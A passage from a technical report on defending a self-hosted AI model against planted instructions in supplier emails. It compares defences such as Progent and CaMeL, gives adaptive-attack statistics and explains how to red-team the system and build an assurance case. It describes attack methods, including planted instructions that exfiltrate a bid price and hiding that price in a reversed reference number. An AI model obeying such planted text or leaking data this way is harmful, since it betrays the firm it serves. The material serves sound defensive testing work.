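None of these designs checks whether the supplier is telling the truth. A slanted summary still reaches the estimator because the policy permits displaying text. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers explicitly excluded such harms from its goals.

False data can also cause a harmful action without any hidden instruction. If an invoice contains an attacker's account number, an agent can follow the user's plan and still pay the attacker. A strict trust label would block that payment, but it would also block payments on honest invoices. The tender firm could avoid both problems by taking account numbers from its own supplier records and using the invoice only for the amount.

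### When the email decides the task

A fixed plan also requires a request clear enough to plan from. Dongol's theorem excludes agents whose model chooses every call as it goes along. "Compare this quote with our bid" can be planned in advance, but "Deal with the emails that came in overnight" can't, because the right actions depend on what the emails contain.

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much the wording of a user's request affects an attack's success, sorting requests by how much each left to outside content. With no defence, a standard attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the request left the choice of action to a document or message, and in no more than 63.9% when the request named the action.

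Progent and two newer systems, DRIFT and ROPE, kept the rate at or below 11% for every type of request. For many open-ended requests, Progent and DRIFT did this by permitting only tools that read information. This blocks the attacker's action, but it can also block one that a legitimate email calls for. The tender firm could instead have the assistant list what senders ask for in the overnight emails, and have an employee turn the items that need action into separate, specific requests.

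### Attackers who know the design

Most of the evidence for these designs comes from tests with fixed attacks. Many filters looked strong in such tests until adaptive attackers defeated them, so in June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent against an attack written for it. They work at LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle.

The test setup resembled a small self-hosted deployment, with the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B running on vLLM with one Nvidia processor. The test covered eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo groups and was run three times. The same small model also wrote Progent's rules. The adaptive attack tried to get the model to change those rules to permit the attacker's action by describing it as a routine step that the user had already approved.

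| Tasks | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The figures are the shares of test cases in which the attacker achieved their goal. Progent cut the average to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. The researchers suspect that disguising the planted instruction made it less forceful, so the agent itself followed it less often. The low figure may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence.

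The average also includes the office tasks, where the model followed none of the planted instructions even without Progent. With Progent, the share of user tasks completed under the standard attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent called a language model about 15 times as often. The researchers didn't try an attack that used the model's parameters, or one that relied only on tools the rules permitted. A competitor who downloads the tender firm's model could try both.

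Ma and colleagues ran a broader test in the same month. A language model revised each planted instruction over six rounds, with only the success rate as feedback. Against GPT-4o-mini, the attacks succeeded in 52.4% of cases with no defence, 28.0% with the filter PIGuard and 7.7% with Progent. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it also reduced completed work the most on four of the five models. Six rounds is far fewer than the 320 tries in Google DeepMind's study, and the attacker wasn't told which defence was in place. The results support checks outside the model over filters, but they don't show how well those checks would work against a patient expert.

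A narrower defence, ordinary code that checks each answer before the user receives it, has withstood a longer attack. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI attacker revised its methods over hundreds of rounds against nine defence setups. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked, while the code check let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. For the tender firm, such a check would also have to cover emails and web requests, and recognise a price that the model had disguised.

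A proof may also cover a different version of a system from the one its developers tested. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that checks each call against the user's request and where the call's data came from. In testing, an adaptive attacker reached none of 30 forbidden goals. But the proof covers a version that never undoes its own blocks, while the tested version can restore a blocked call if a second check finds that the user authorised it.

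A design can lose even more of its protection when it is adapted. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of planted instructions, adapted CaMeL and Progent in simplified form for agents that run commands on a computer. Neither version measurably reduced successful attacks. The paper limits this finding to its own adaptations, but an operator who adapts a published design to different tools takes the same risk.

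## What can security testing show, and what can it not?

The tender firm can attack its own assistant to find out whether the defences work. A tester sets up a copy of the assistant with a made-up bid price, sends it emails with planted instructions and checks whether the price leaks. One leak refutes the firm's claim that outsiders' emails and web pages can't expose the price. A test with no leaks supports the claim but doesn't prove it, and the strength of that support depends on how many attacks the tester tried and how the tester chose them.

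### What a run of failures proves

Suppose that every attack has the same chance *p* of succeeding and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the next. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were large, a long run of failures would be very unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would make the run less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives

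*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is the 95% upper limit on the success rate. It is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 failures in a row, the limit is 1%, so the firm still can't rule out that one email in a hundred works.

If each email from a competitor has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The competitor could send 100 in about five months by sending one each working day under various suppliers' names. An email counts as an attempt only if the assistant reads it, so the competitor also needs the operator's staff to keep asking the assistant about these messages without becoming suspicious.

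| Failed tests in a row | Upper limit on success per attempt | Chance that 100 attempts succeed at least once, at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

To show that 100 emails from an attacker have at most a 5% chance of even one success, the firm needs to run about 5,840 test attacks and see all of them fail. That is about 58 tests for each email it expects from an attacker.

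If attempt 250 succeeds and the firm changes its filter to block that email, it has to restart the count from zero, because the 249 earlier failed attempts were made against the old system.

### Some scenarios are easier to attack

Real attacks don't all have the same chance of success. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, is an example. A chart in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* showed that attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time when the attacker had one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. These figures are from Willison (2025), *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, which copied them from the chart.

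According to the model's system card, a safety report by Anthropic, those attempt counts belong to Gray Swan's benchmark for assistants that use tools, although Narisetty and colleagues describe the results as being for coding tasks. The figures probably include attacks by users as well as planted instructions. In the coding test, when the model reasoned step by step before answering, attacks succeeded in 0.3% of cases with one attempt and 10.0% with 200.

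If each attempt on the tool-use benchmark had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 38% in ten attempts and 99% in 100. The measured figure for 100 attempts was far lower, probably because the scenarios varied in difficulty. Attackers quickly succeeded in the easy ones, and further attempts on the hard ones mostly failed.

The table compares the measured figures with three simple models. The two mixtures are invented, with numbers chosen to fit the results.

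| Attempts | Measured | Same 4.7% chance everywhere | 63% of scenarios at 7.5%, the rest impossible | Half of scenarios at 9.1%, half at 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% | 32% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% | 63% |
| 1,000 | Not measured | Almost 100% | 63% | 98% |

Both mixtures fit the measurements fairly well, but they predict very different results for 1,000 attempts. In one, an attacker gains nothing after the first hundred attempts, while in the other the attacker eventually breaks nearly everything. The published figures don't show which is closer to the truth, so an operator shouldn't use a test of 100 attempts to predict the result of 1,000.

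An average can also hide a weakness confined to one scenario. In July 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5, including a test in which the model operated a computer through its screen. An automated attacker called Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. With step-by-step reasoning on and no added safeguards, 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario.

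In that scenario, the success rate was 7.5%, and at that rate at least one of ten attempts would succeed more than half the time. In each of the other 13, all 200 attempts failed, which puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 1.5%. The average of 0.54% therefore describes each of the 14 poorly. If the tender firm tests its assistant with quotes, invoices, delivery notices and web pages, it should report the results for each separately, because a competitor who finds the weak one will keep using it.

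Differences between scenarios also affect how much a perfect score shows. In another test of Opus 5, professional attackers made ten attempts in each of 129 web-browsing scenarios, with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, and none succeeded. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the upper limit on success per attempt would be 0.23%. If the ten attempts in a scenario always succeeded or failed together, the test would amount to 129 independent trials, and the limit would be 2.3%. The right limit is probably between the two. An operator who runs one attack thousands of times in a single scenario learns little about other scenarios.

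### Attacks that nobody tried

The upper limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. A competitor will prefer an email that the tester never thought of to one picked at random from the tester's collection.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, showed how much this can matter in January 2025. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes AgentDojo benchmark tests of an assistant that ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models that best resisted planted instructions.

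The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI staff and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model using a random selection of the office tasks, and tested them on office tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. It also worked in the benchmark's other three settings, which it was not designed for.

Running the old attack 10,000 times would have measured its 11% success rate more precisely, but would not have revealed the 81%. The new attacks also succeeded on tasks that were not used to develop them. This matters to the tender firm because a competitor can prepare an email without knowing exactly what the estimator will ask.

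CAISI also compared five things an attacker might want, from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's five largest files. On average, attacks succeeded 57% of the time with one attempt and 80% within 25. File theft succeeded less often than most of the other goals but would do far more damage than an unwanted email, a difference an operator hides by reporting only the average.

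More recent results also show that success rates depend on the attacker. Damianakis and Psounis tested Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model that a small firm could run. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in 10.4% of scenarios. Their own program, AUTOPI, rewrote that attack after each failure and succeeded in 68.2%. With a similar amount of computing, a model trained to carry out attacks succeeded in 84.1%. The model under attack was the same each time, so a success rate means little without a description of the attacker.

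A skilled attacker can also miss whole families of attack. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general-purpose attacker in 60% of scenarios. When Google restricted the attacker to forging conversation turns, the model withstood it in only 36%, so the general-purpose attacker had evidently not explored that technique thoroughly. Damianakis and Psounis therefore recommend reporting which techniques a test covered and which of them worked, in addition to the success rate, though such a report still can't cover techniques that nobody has invented.

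### Learning from near misses

A tester can learn more from a failed attack by measuring how likely it was to succeed. A model's output is partly random, so a malicious email that fails in one test might still succeed once in every 10,000 times the model reads it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses such small probabilities to predict failures that a test is too short to produce.

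The researchers first estimate each prompt's chance *p* of causing the unwanted behaviour. They can run the prompt many times or, with less computation, calculate the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. They then convert each chance into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. At the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score increases. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate how likely the worst prompt in a much larger collection is to cause the behaviour.

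The researchers tested this method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In a wider set of tests, the method underestimated the worst prompt's risk, the more dangerous error for an operator, 34% of the time.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) similarly estimates the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts will exceed a risk threshold. If *F* is the share of test prompts below that threshold, the chance is 1 − *F*^*n*. The researchers tested these forecasts on 7,725 prompts, made by rewording 309 originals 25 times each, using 30% of the prompts to predict the model's behaviour on the other 70%.

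A self-hosting firm can use these methods easily because it can read its model's probabilities directly. It could measure how likely the model was to begin a forbidden web request after each test email, and investigate the emails that made this most likely, even if none succeeded. The probability of one exact tool call is a low estimate of the chance of a leak, since the model could leak the price in many other ways.

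Both methods assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues limit their misuse forecasts to attackers who don't adapt. The methods can therefore help the firm estimate what would happen if it received a hundred times as many emails like its test emails, but they can't predict what a competitor would write after studying the firm's defences.

### A test for the tender assistant

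The firm should test a full copy of the application, with the same model file, instructions, filters, tools and chat window. Testing the model alone can overstate the risk. In Anthropic's browsing test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.70% of attempts without safeguards and in none with them. Testing the model alone can also understate the risk, because it would miss a chat window that leaks the price by loading an image.

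The copy should contain the kinds of document the firm handles, including old quotes and scanned letters, but with a made-up price in the bid file. Testers should connect it to mailboxes and web servers that they control, and record every email, web request, image request and name lookup. An attack succeeds if the price reaches one of those machines, whatever the assistant writes on the screen. Testers also need to look for the price split into pieces or encoded, since a search for the plain number would miss both.

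Testers should know which model, filters and rules the firm uses. A real competitor may know less, but an attack that fails only because the tester lacked a tool's name will start working once somebody reveals that name. Damianakis and Psounis took attacks that had worked on an undefended model and replayed them once, unchanged, against three systems that restrict tools. Between 2.6% and 8.3% still worked. They call these figures a lower bound because they had not adapted the attacks to the defences.

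It makes sense to divide the test into two stages, as CAISI did. In the first, attackers practise on some of the tasks and use the results to improve their emails. In the second, they try their best emails on tasks they haven't seen, without feedback. The second stage is closer to the position of a competitor who has practised on a downloaded model and must now email the real firm. The formula for a run of failures also fits this stage better, because no attempt depends on the result of another.

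Before starting, the firm should write down the budget, including the number of scenarios, the attempts in each, the hours of human work and the computing time. A month of testing without a successful attack is stronger evidence of security than an afternoon. The number of scenarios also limits how precise the result can be. Anthropic tested computer use by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the older model it compared with Opus 4.5, with and without added safeguards. Attackers eventually broke 85.7% of the scenarios without the safeguards and 92.9% with them. The test had so few scenarios that a difference of this size can easily be chance.

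An attack success rate of zero needs checking too. When Narisetty and colleagues found that no attack succeeded on AgentDojo's office tasks, even without a defence, they looked for a fault in the test. The planted instruction had reached the model in a calendar entry, but the model had answered the user's question instead of following it. When they asked the model directly to do what the attacker wanted, it managed only three of the six actions. A failed attack isn't evidence that a defence works if the model couldn't have carried out the action anyway. The tender firm should therefore run the same attacks with its defences off, and check that the assistant can send the made-up price when a tester openly asks it to.

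The firm also has to measure how much the defences interfere with ordinary work. Testers can give the assistant normal requests, such as comparing two quotes or drafting an order, with the defences on and off, and count how many tasks it finishes and how often it asks an employee for approval. In Damianakis and Psounis's test, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 18 to 32 percentage points under the three systems that restrict tools. If staff find the assistant too restricted, they may start pasting documents into a different one.

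Finally, the firm should repeat the test after each change, because earlier results may not predict later ones. Opus 4.5 with step-by-step reasoning had withstood all of Shade's attempts in the computer-use test. Its successor, Opus 4.6, failed in 17.8% of cases at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, according to the trade publication VentureBeat. Anthropic had said it would build stronger attacks for this test, so the newer model may not have been weaker.

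A self-hosting firm should retest after adding a tool, rewriting the instructions or updating the server, even if the model file stays the same. It should also retest when much better attacking programs appear.

### People, programs and a small budget

Programs can make far more attack attempts than people and can repeat the same test after every update. The AUTOPI search that used the least computing made about 91,000 attempts on Qwen3.6-35B in about 29 hours of processor time. AUTOPI's code is public, and a firm that already owns suitable hardware could run a smaller search over a weekend, once a programmer had connected AUTOPI to the firm's own application. The attempts would take longer if the assistant reads long documents.

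This search also shows the risk of relying on one limited program. It tried each technique in its catalogue once per scenario, did not revise failed emails, and broke 24.4% of scenarios. The more persistent search, which reworked the standard attack, broke 68.2% of nearly the same set.

People are better at noticing something odd about a particular firm. An estimator might know that the assistant treats a revised drawing differently from a quote, or that staff always open messages from one supplier. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that contests between human attackers give a better idea of how defences will hold up against real adversaries, because people keep looking for new attacks and fit them to the target. People also beat the automated search in Nasr and colleagues' contest, but hundreds took part, far more than a small firm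 could hire.

Mixed teams use people to find new attack ideas and programs to try many versions of them. Gray Swan's Shade, for example, combines automated search and training with human suggestions. PIMiner, an attack program built by Wang and colleagues, saves each strategy in a readable text file with examples and a note of when it fails. A tester could add a strategy based on the firm's own correspondence and have the program adapt it to many tasks. The published tests don't show which kind of team gives the best value, because their targets and budgets differ.

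For the tender firm, a reasonable plan might be a week of testing by someone who knows the application, followed by several thousand automated attempts that include that person's best ideas. If the tester writes 20 emails a day and all 100 fail, the upper limit on the success rate is still 3%, but the week is worth paying for because the tester may find a serious flaw. The automated attempts can lower that limit to 0.05%, but only for the kinds of email the program writes. If the firm can afford an outside specialist once a year, that person should start with the attacks that worked in earlier tests, because a small change may get one of them past the repair.

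The parts of the assistant that are ordinary code are much easier to test. Damianakis and Psounis point out that rewriting an attack can't test a design such as CaMeL, which is meant to resist planted text however it is worded. A tester can instead replace the model with a short script that behaves like a completely fooled one. The script reads a supplier's email and then tries to send the made-up price through every tool, to every type of recipient, in plain text and in pieces. If a fixed rule is supposed to block all web requests after the assistant has read an email, the script can attempt a request directly, so the tester doesn't need 300 differently worded emails. A single request that gets through reveals a fault in the rule or in the code that applies it.

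## What evidence should an operator assemble?

The firm can run a script that imitates a fooled model to show that the tender assistant's monitor blocks every web request. It needs other evidence to show that a stranger can't connect to the inference server and that nobody altered the model file before the firm installed it. To support its claim about the tender price, the firm needs what engineers call an assurance case, which consists of all this evidence and an explanation of how it supports the claim.

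*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes an assurance case as a hierarchy of claims. Evidence, such as test results, supports the lowest claims, and these support the claim at the top. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims. Companies in fields such as aviation and nuclear power have long used assurance cases to persuade regulators that their systems are safe.

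A case should also list its assumptions and its possible defeaters, which are facts that would undermine the argument. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a test email that gets the assistant to reveal the price. An undercutting defeater removes the support for a claim without showing that it is false. For example, if the firm discovers that its test emails all went to a spam folder, the clean test result isn't evidence either way about whether the assistant leaks.

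### The claim at the top

"The assistant is secure" can't be the top claim, because no evidence could settle it. The tender firm could claim this instead:

*Until bids close, nobody who controls only the content of supplier emails can cause the deployment to send the tender price outside the firm, or to send any message that an employee has not approved.*

The claim doesn't cover hostile web pages, so the firm has to remove the web-fetching tool and have staff look up steel prices themselves. Nor does it cover slanted comparisons, or anything an employee reveals through a decision, such as asking for a revised quote. The case should list these exclusions beside the claim, so that a director who reads only the first page doesn't think the claim covers them.

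Six supporting claims might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Main evidence | Strength | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm has listed every route by which outsiders' text reaches the model | Inventory based on the application's code; test phrases traced through the logs | Moderate; it can miss a route nobody considered | A logged prompt with outside text from an unlisted source |
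| Ordinary code checks every outbound channel | Firewall and browser settings; tests with a script that imitates a fooled model | Strong for the channels tested | One test message that gets out |
| Outsiders can't reach the inference server, and it has current patches | Connection attempts from outside and from an office computer; software versions compared with published flaws | Strong on the day of the check, weaker afterwards | A reply to a request without a key; a newly published flaw |
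| The firm knows where its model and software came from | Signatures, hashes and a comparison of the chat template with the original | Strong against later tampering, weak against a backdoor in the original | A changed hash; news that someone poisoned the training data |
| The remaining harm from planted instructions is measured and tolerable | Results of adaptive attacks; checks on how often staff catch errors | Limited to attacks like those tested | A better attacker who succeeds more often |
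| Staff would notice an attack and contain it | Unannounced drills; records of alarms and responses | Moderate for attacks that set off alarms, weak for the rest | A drill that nobody notices |

The first row is harder to support than it looks because outside text can arrive in more places than the body of an email. A tester can put a different nonsense phrase in the sender's name, the subject line, a scanned page, and an attachment's file name, metadata and white text, then search the logged prompts to see which phrases reached the model. The tester should also check calendar invitations and error messages this way.

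Later guidance from the NSA and its partners offers a checklist for tracing the origin of the model and software. According to Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance*, it covers training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services. The tender firm can probably document most of these, but it will know little about a downloaded model's training data. The case should state this gap, because a matching hash doesn't show what data the model was trained on.

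The first four claims are enough to keep the price inside the firm, even if the model obeys every planted instruction. OWASP also recommends designing for that possibility, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A security argument that relied on the model resisting such instructions would fail as soon as somebody found an email it obeyed.

Doubts about the four claims add up. If the firm is 95% confident in each, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%. A fifth defence helps only if it still works when one of the others has failed, whereas adding another claim that must also be true weakens the case.

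### A supporting claim that fails

Suppose that in the firm's first design, the assistant reads the supplier's email, opens the bid file, displays a comparison and drafts a reply in one session. Ordinary code searches the draft for the bid price, and the estimator then approves the exact text.

A tester replaces the model with a script that drafts a reply containing the reference "Q-0000814", whose digits are the bid, 4180000, written backwards. The search finds nothing, the estimator sees an ordinary reference number, and the approved reply carries the price to the tester's mailbox.

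Code checked the outbound channel, as the supporting claim requires, but the firm wrongly assumed that code looking for the price would recognise it in any form. The firm could add reversed numbers to the search, but a competitor could then encode the price in words, dates or the first letter of each sentence.

A better fix is to split the work into two sessions. The comparison session reads the quote and the bid file, and its only output is plain text on the estimator's screen. The reply session reads the supplier's email and a small folder of facts that suppliers may know, such as the site address and delivery dates. It can draft a message for approval, but it can't open the bid file or the general archive, and it receives nothing from the comparison session.

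The firm then replaces the failed claim with two more precise ones: the session that receives the price can't send anything, and the price never reaches the session that can send. The fooled-model script can test the first claim by trying every channel. Dongol's fence theorem could add a proof if the application meets the theorem's conditions.

To test the second claim, the tester runs a reply session on a copy of the system with the bid price set to £4,180,000 and saves every prompt the application sends to the model. The tester then changes the price to £3,950,000 and repeats the session with the same email, clock time and scripted model outputs. If the two sets of prompts are identical, the prompts in that session don't depend on the price, so no wording in the email could have made the model reveal it.

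The test can miss the secret price if it also appears outside the bid file, such as in a cost spreadsheet or an internal email. Changing the bid file won't change that copy, so the prompts will match even though both contain the price. The tester therefore has to change the price everywhere it appears. Limiting the reply session to a short list of files makes it much easier to check that every copy has been changed.

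With this design, the assistant can no longer draft answers that depend on the bid, such as counter-offers, so the estimator has to write them. The estimator also works in both sessions and could paste part of a comparison into a request for a reply. The application can block exact copies but not paraphrases. The case therefore depends on staff keeping the two apart, and the firm should keep the search for the price as a backup.

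### How much remaining harm is tolerable?

Splitting the sessions doesn't stop a planted line from putting a false figure in the comparison. The top claim doesn't cover this harm, but the firm still has to decide whether it can accept the risk.

Suppose testers who keep improving their emails get a false price into the comparison in 60 of 200 attempts, or 30%. The firm requires estimators to check every price against the original quote. To test this check, it gives them 40 comparisons with one wrong figure each, and they catch 36. If they miss one error in ten, about 3% of attacks would lead to a wrong figure in a decision.

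The 3% is a rough estimate. With only 40 trials, the true rate of missed errors could be as high as 21% at the 95% confidence level, which would double the result to about 6%. Multiplying the two rates also assumes that errors caused by an attacker are as easy to spot as those the firm made up, but an attacker may choose figures that look right.

Whether 3% or 6% is acceptable depends on the size of the order. The firm might accept either for a few boxes of bolts, but for the main steel contract it could require a second person to read the quote without seeing the assistant's summary. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* recommends documenting threats, potential impacts and the acceptance of risk. The tender firm should also record who accepted the risk, preferably someone who would be held responsible for a bad order.

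### What to log

David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, which may mean recording the model's tool use and its full input and output. The tender firm should also record the source of each passage in the prompt and every decision the monitor makes. If each entry includes the hashes of the model file, chat template and rules in use, an investigator can tell which version of the system an attack reached.

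Anyone who breaks into the server will want to delete the traces. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* recommends storing backups, particularly of logs, where nobody can alter them.

Failed actions are often the most useful entries. David C expects most attackers to need several attempts, so a failed tool call may reveal an attack before it succeeds. For the tender assistant, these would be worth investigating:

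- The model calls a tool that doesn't exist, perhaps because the email's writer guessed its name.
- The monitor blocks a message to an unknown recipient just after the model has read a supplier's email.
- The reply session tries to open the bid file.
- An answer contains a link to an outside image, which the plain-text display doesn't load.
- Several emails arrive with nearly the same wording, and a failed call follows each one.
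- An email contains the markers that the model uses to separate speakers.

Models also make mistaken tool calls when no one is attacking, and these set off alarms. If the assistant reads 1,000 emails a week and makes one mistaken call per 1,000, staff can investigate every alarm. At one per 20 emails, they would face 50 alarms a week and would soon stop investigating them. Before going live, the firm should measure how many alarms ordinary mail causes and correct the tool descriptions or instructions that cause the mistaken calls.

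### Attacks practised elsewhere

A competitor who tests attack emails on a downloaded copy of the model leaves no failed calls in the firm's logs. The email they finally send may leave none either, if it triggers only permitted actions. The operator therefore can't cite an absence of failed calls as evidence that the defences work.

But the competitor's copy differs from the real system, so even an email carefully tested on the copy may cause a failed call. The firm should investigate even one unexplained block after an outside email instead of waiting for a pattern.

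The tender firm can also set up a honeypot, which is a decoy for attackers. Dykstra (2026) notes in *Accountable partial understanding* that honeypots turn an attacker's incomplete knowledge into an advantage for the defender. The firm could put a file called "Final tender price" in the reply session's folder, with a false figure in it so that a leak wouldn't reveal the real price. A competitor who rehearsed the attack elsewhere can't tell that the file is a decoy. Ordinary replies don't need the file, so any attempt to open it should raise an alarm.

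This works only because the reply session has no legitimate use for the bid. In the original single-session design, the model might have opened the decoy during an ordinary comparison, set off false alarms and given the estimator the wrong price.

### From alarm to response

An alarm has to reach someone who can act on it in time. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned that automated attacks may unfold faster than people can respond. The application should therefore automatically end a session when the monitor blocks a suspicious call, keep the logs and hold any drafts awaiting approval. Staff can then search the archive for other documents with the same planted text.

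A firm can't take back a price that has leaked to a competitor, but it can change its bid if it learns of the leak before the deadline. To test how quickly the firm would find out, a tester could send a harmless planted email without warning and time how long it takes for someone with authority over the bid to hear about it. A result of four days would disprove the claim that staff can contain an attack in the week of the deadline.

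### What official documents require

The most detailed official list of duties for an operator is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), from the European standards organisation ETSI. It replaced ETSI's technical specification TS 104 223 in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it.

The ETSI standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It requires an operator to keep an inventory of assets and their connections, give the AI system only the permissions it needs, test the system before deployment, and re-run evaluations on any released model the operator plans to use. The operator must also log what the system and its users do, but the standard only recommends analysing the logs and using independent security testers. An operator could therefore meet the requirements even if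 nobody reads the logs and its own developers run the tests.

One provision of the ETSI standard comes close to requiring resistance to planted instructions. Developers and operators must ensure that AI systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks", which ETSI defines broadly enough to include planted instructions, though the standard names indirect prompt injection only in its introduction. But the standard sets no success rate, attack budget or method of proof. It lets operators weigh the cost of controls against their tolerance for risk, and warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite those controls.

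*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, the 2024 guidance from the NSA and its partners, mentions prompt injection only as an example of why operators should check and clean input. It recommends hiring outside experts to attack a system that is ready to deploy, and running a full evaluation before switching to a new model version. Following this guidance or ETSI's standard would give an operator useful evidence for a security case, but neither requires proof that planted instructions will fail.

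NIST is working on more specific advice. Its SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls, and an overlay adapts the catalogue to one type of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes overlays for language-model assistants, single agents and groups of agents. The title follows a September 2026 presidential order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", so the proposal covers ordinary AI systems too. When NIST updated the project page on 20 October 2026, the only outline available was for predictive AI. The tender firm can use the general catalogue now, but it can't yet claim to meet a NIST overlay for its kind of assistant.

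*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), describes indirect prompt injection as an intrinsic vulnerability of language models built into applications. *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* (Paganini, 2025) reports that BSI published a guide to countermeasures for developers and IT managers in November 2025. According to Deutscher Präventionstag, a German crime-prevention organisation, the guide includes a checklist of basic measures but isn't meant to be exhaustive, and how much a measure helps depends heavily on the individual case. A completed checklist would be good evidence that the firm considered the usual defences, but it would do little to show that they stop a particular competitor.

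BSI also wrote *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026) with its French counterpart, ANSSI. The paper recommends limiting access rights and having people supervise critical decisions. Both recommendations fit the tender firm's split sessions and approved replies.

### The EU's legal duty

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. Planting an instruction is one such attempt. The measures against these attempts must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, but the Act doesn't require proof that every attack will fail.

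The duty also covers fewer systems than its wording may suggest. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so a model that sorts job applications would probably be covered, but it does not list comparing steel quotes. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended the Act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the regulation postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

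A European standard meant to spell out the cybersecurity duty, prEN 18282, is still a draft. According to its abstract on StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* page, the standard will provide objective criteria for judging technical measures and covers poisoned training data, poisoned models and inputs designed to make a model err. The German standards body DIN's entry for the draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), shows that public comments closed on 15 July 2026.

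Certification is at an early stage too. TS 104 216, a companion to ETSI's baseline, describes how to assess a system against it. ETSI's implementation guide, TR 104 128, mentions specifications that could inform "future assurance and certification programmes". A certificate based on the baseline would show a customer that the tender firm keeps an inventory, runs tests and has a recovery plan. The firm would still need its own evidence that the reply session never receives the price.

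### When to reopen the case

An assurance case describes the system on the day the tender firm collected the evidence. ETSI (2026) introduced a method for continuous assessment, TS 104 008, because a single audit is no longer enough for AI systems that keep changing. If the case records which evidence depends on which component, the firm doesn't have to collect all the evidence again after each change.

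| Event | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New tool or newly approved website | Entry routes, outbound channels and remaining harm |
| New model, adapter, chat template or compressed version | Origin, remaining harm and the rate of false alarms |
| New data source, such as a shared project folder | Entry routes, and whether the source contains the bid price |
| Published flaw in the server, application or browser | Whether the firm runs the affected version, and whether anyone used the flaw before the patch |
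| New attack technique or much stronger attacking program | Remaining harm, and any filter the case relies on |
| Staff start approving replies on their phones | Whether the phone shows the whole message and loads outside images |
| A leak, or a blocked call that nobody can explain | Every claim that the event might contradict |

Replacing the model takes less work if the earlier tests assumed the old model was completely fooled. The limits on the two sessions don't depend on how well the old model behaved, so the firm only has to confirm that the application handles the new model's tool calls in the same way. If the case had relied on the old model's resistance to planted instructions, its main evidence would not apply to the new one.

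The firm can detect many changes automatically. At each start, the application can compare the hashes of the model, template, instructions and rules with those in the case, and stop if any differ. This comparison can't detect a newly published flaw, so somebody has to follow the security notices for each program on the inventory. Some evidence should expire after a set time, even if no change has been detected. The check that outsiders can't reach the server might be valid for a week, for example, because an administrator can expose the server by changing a single setting.

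### Can the case become paperwork?

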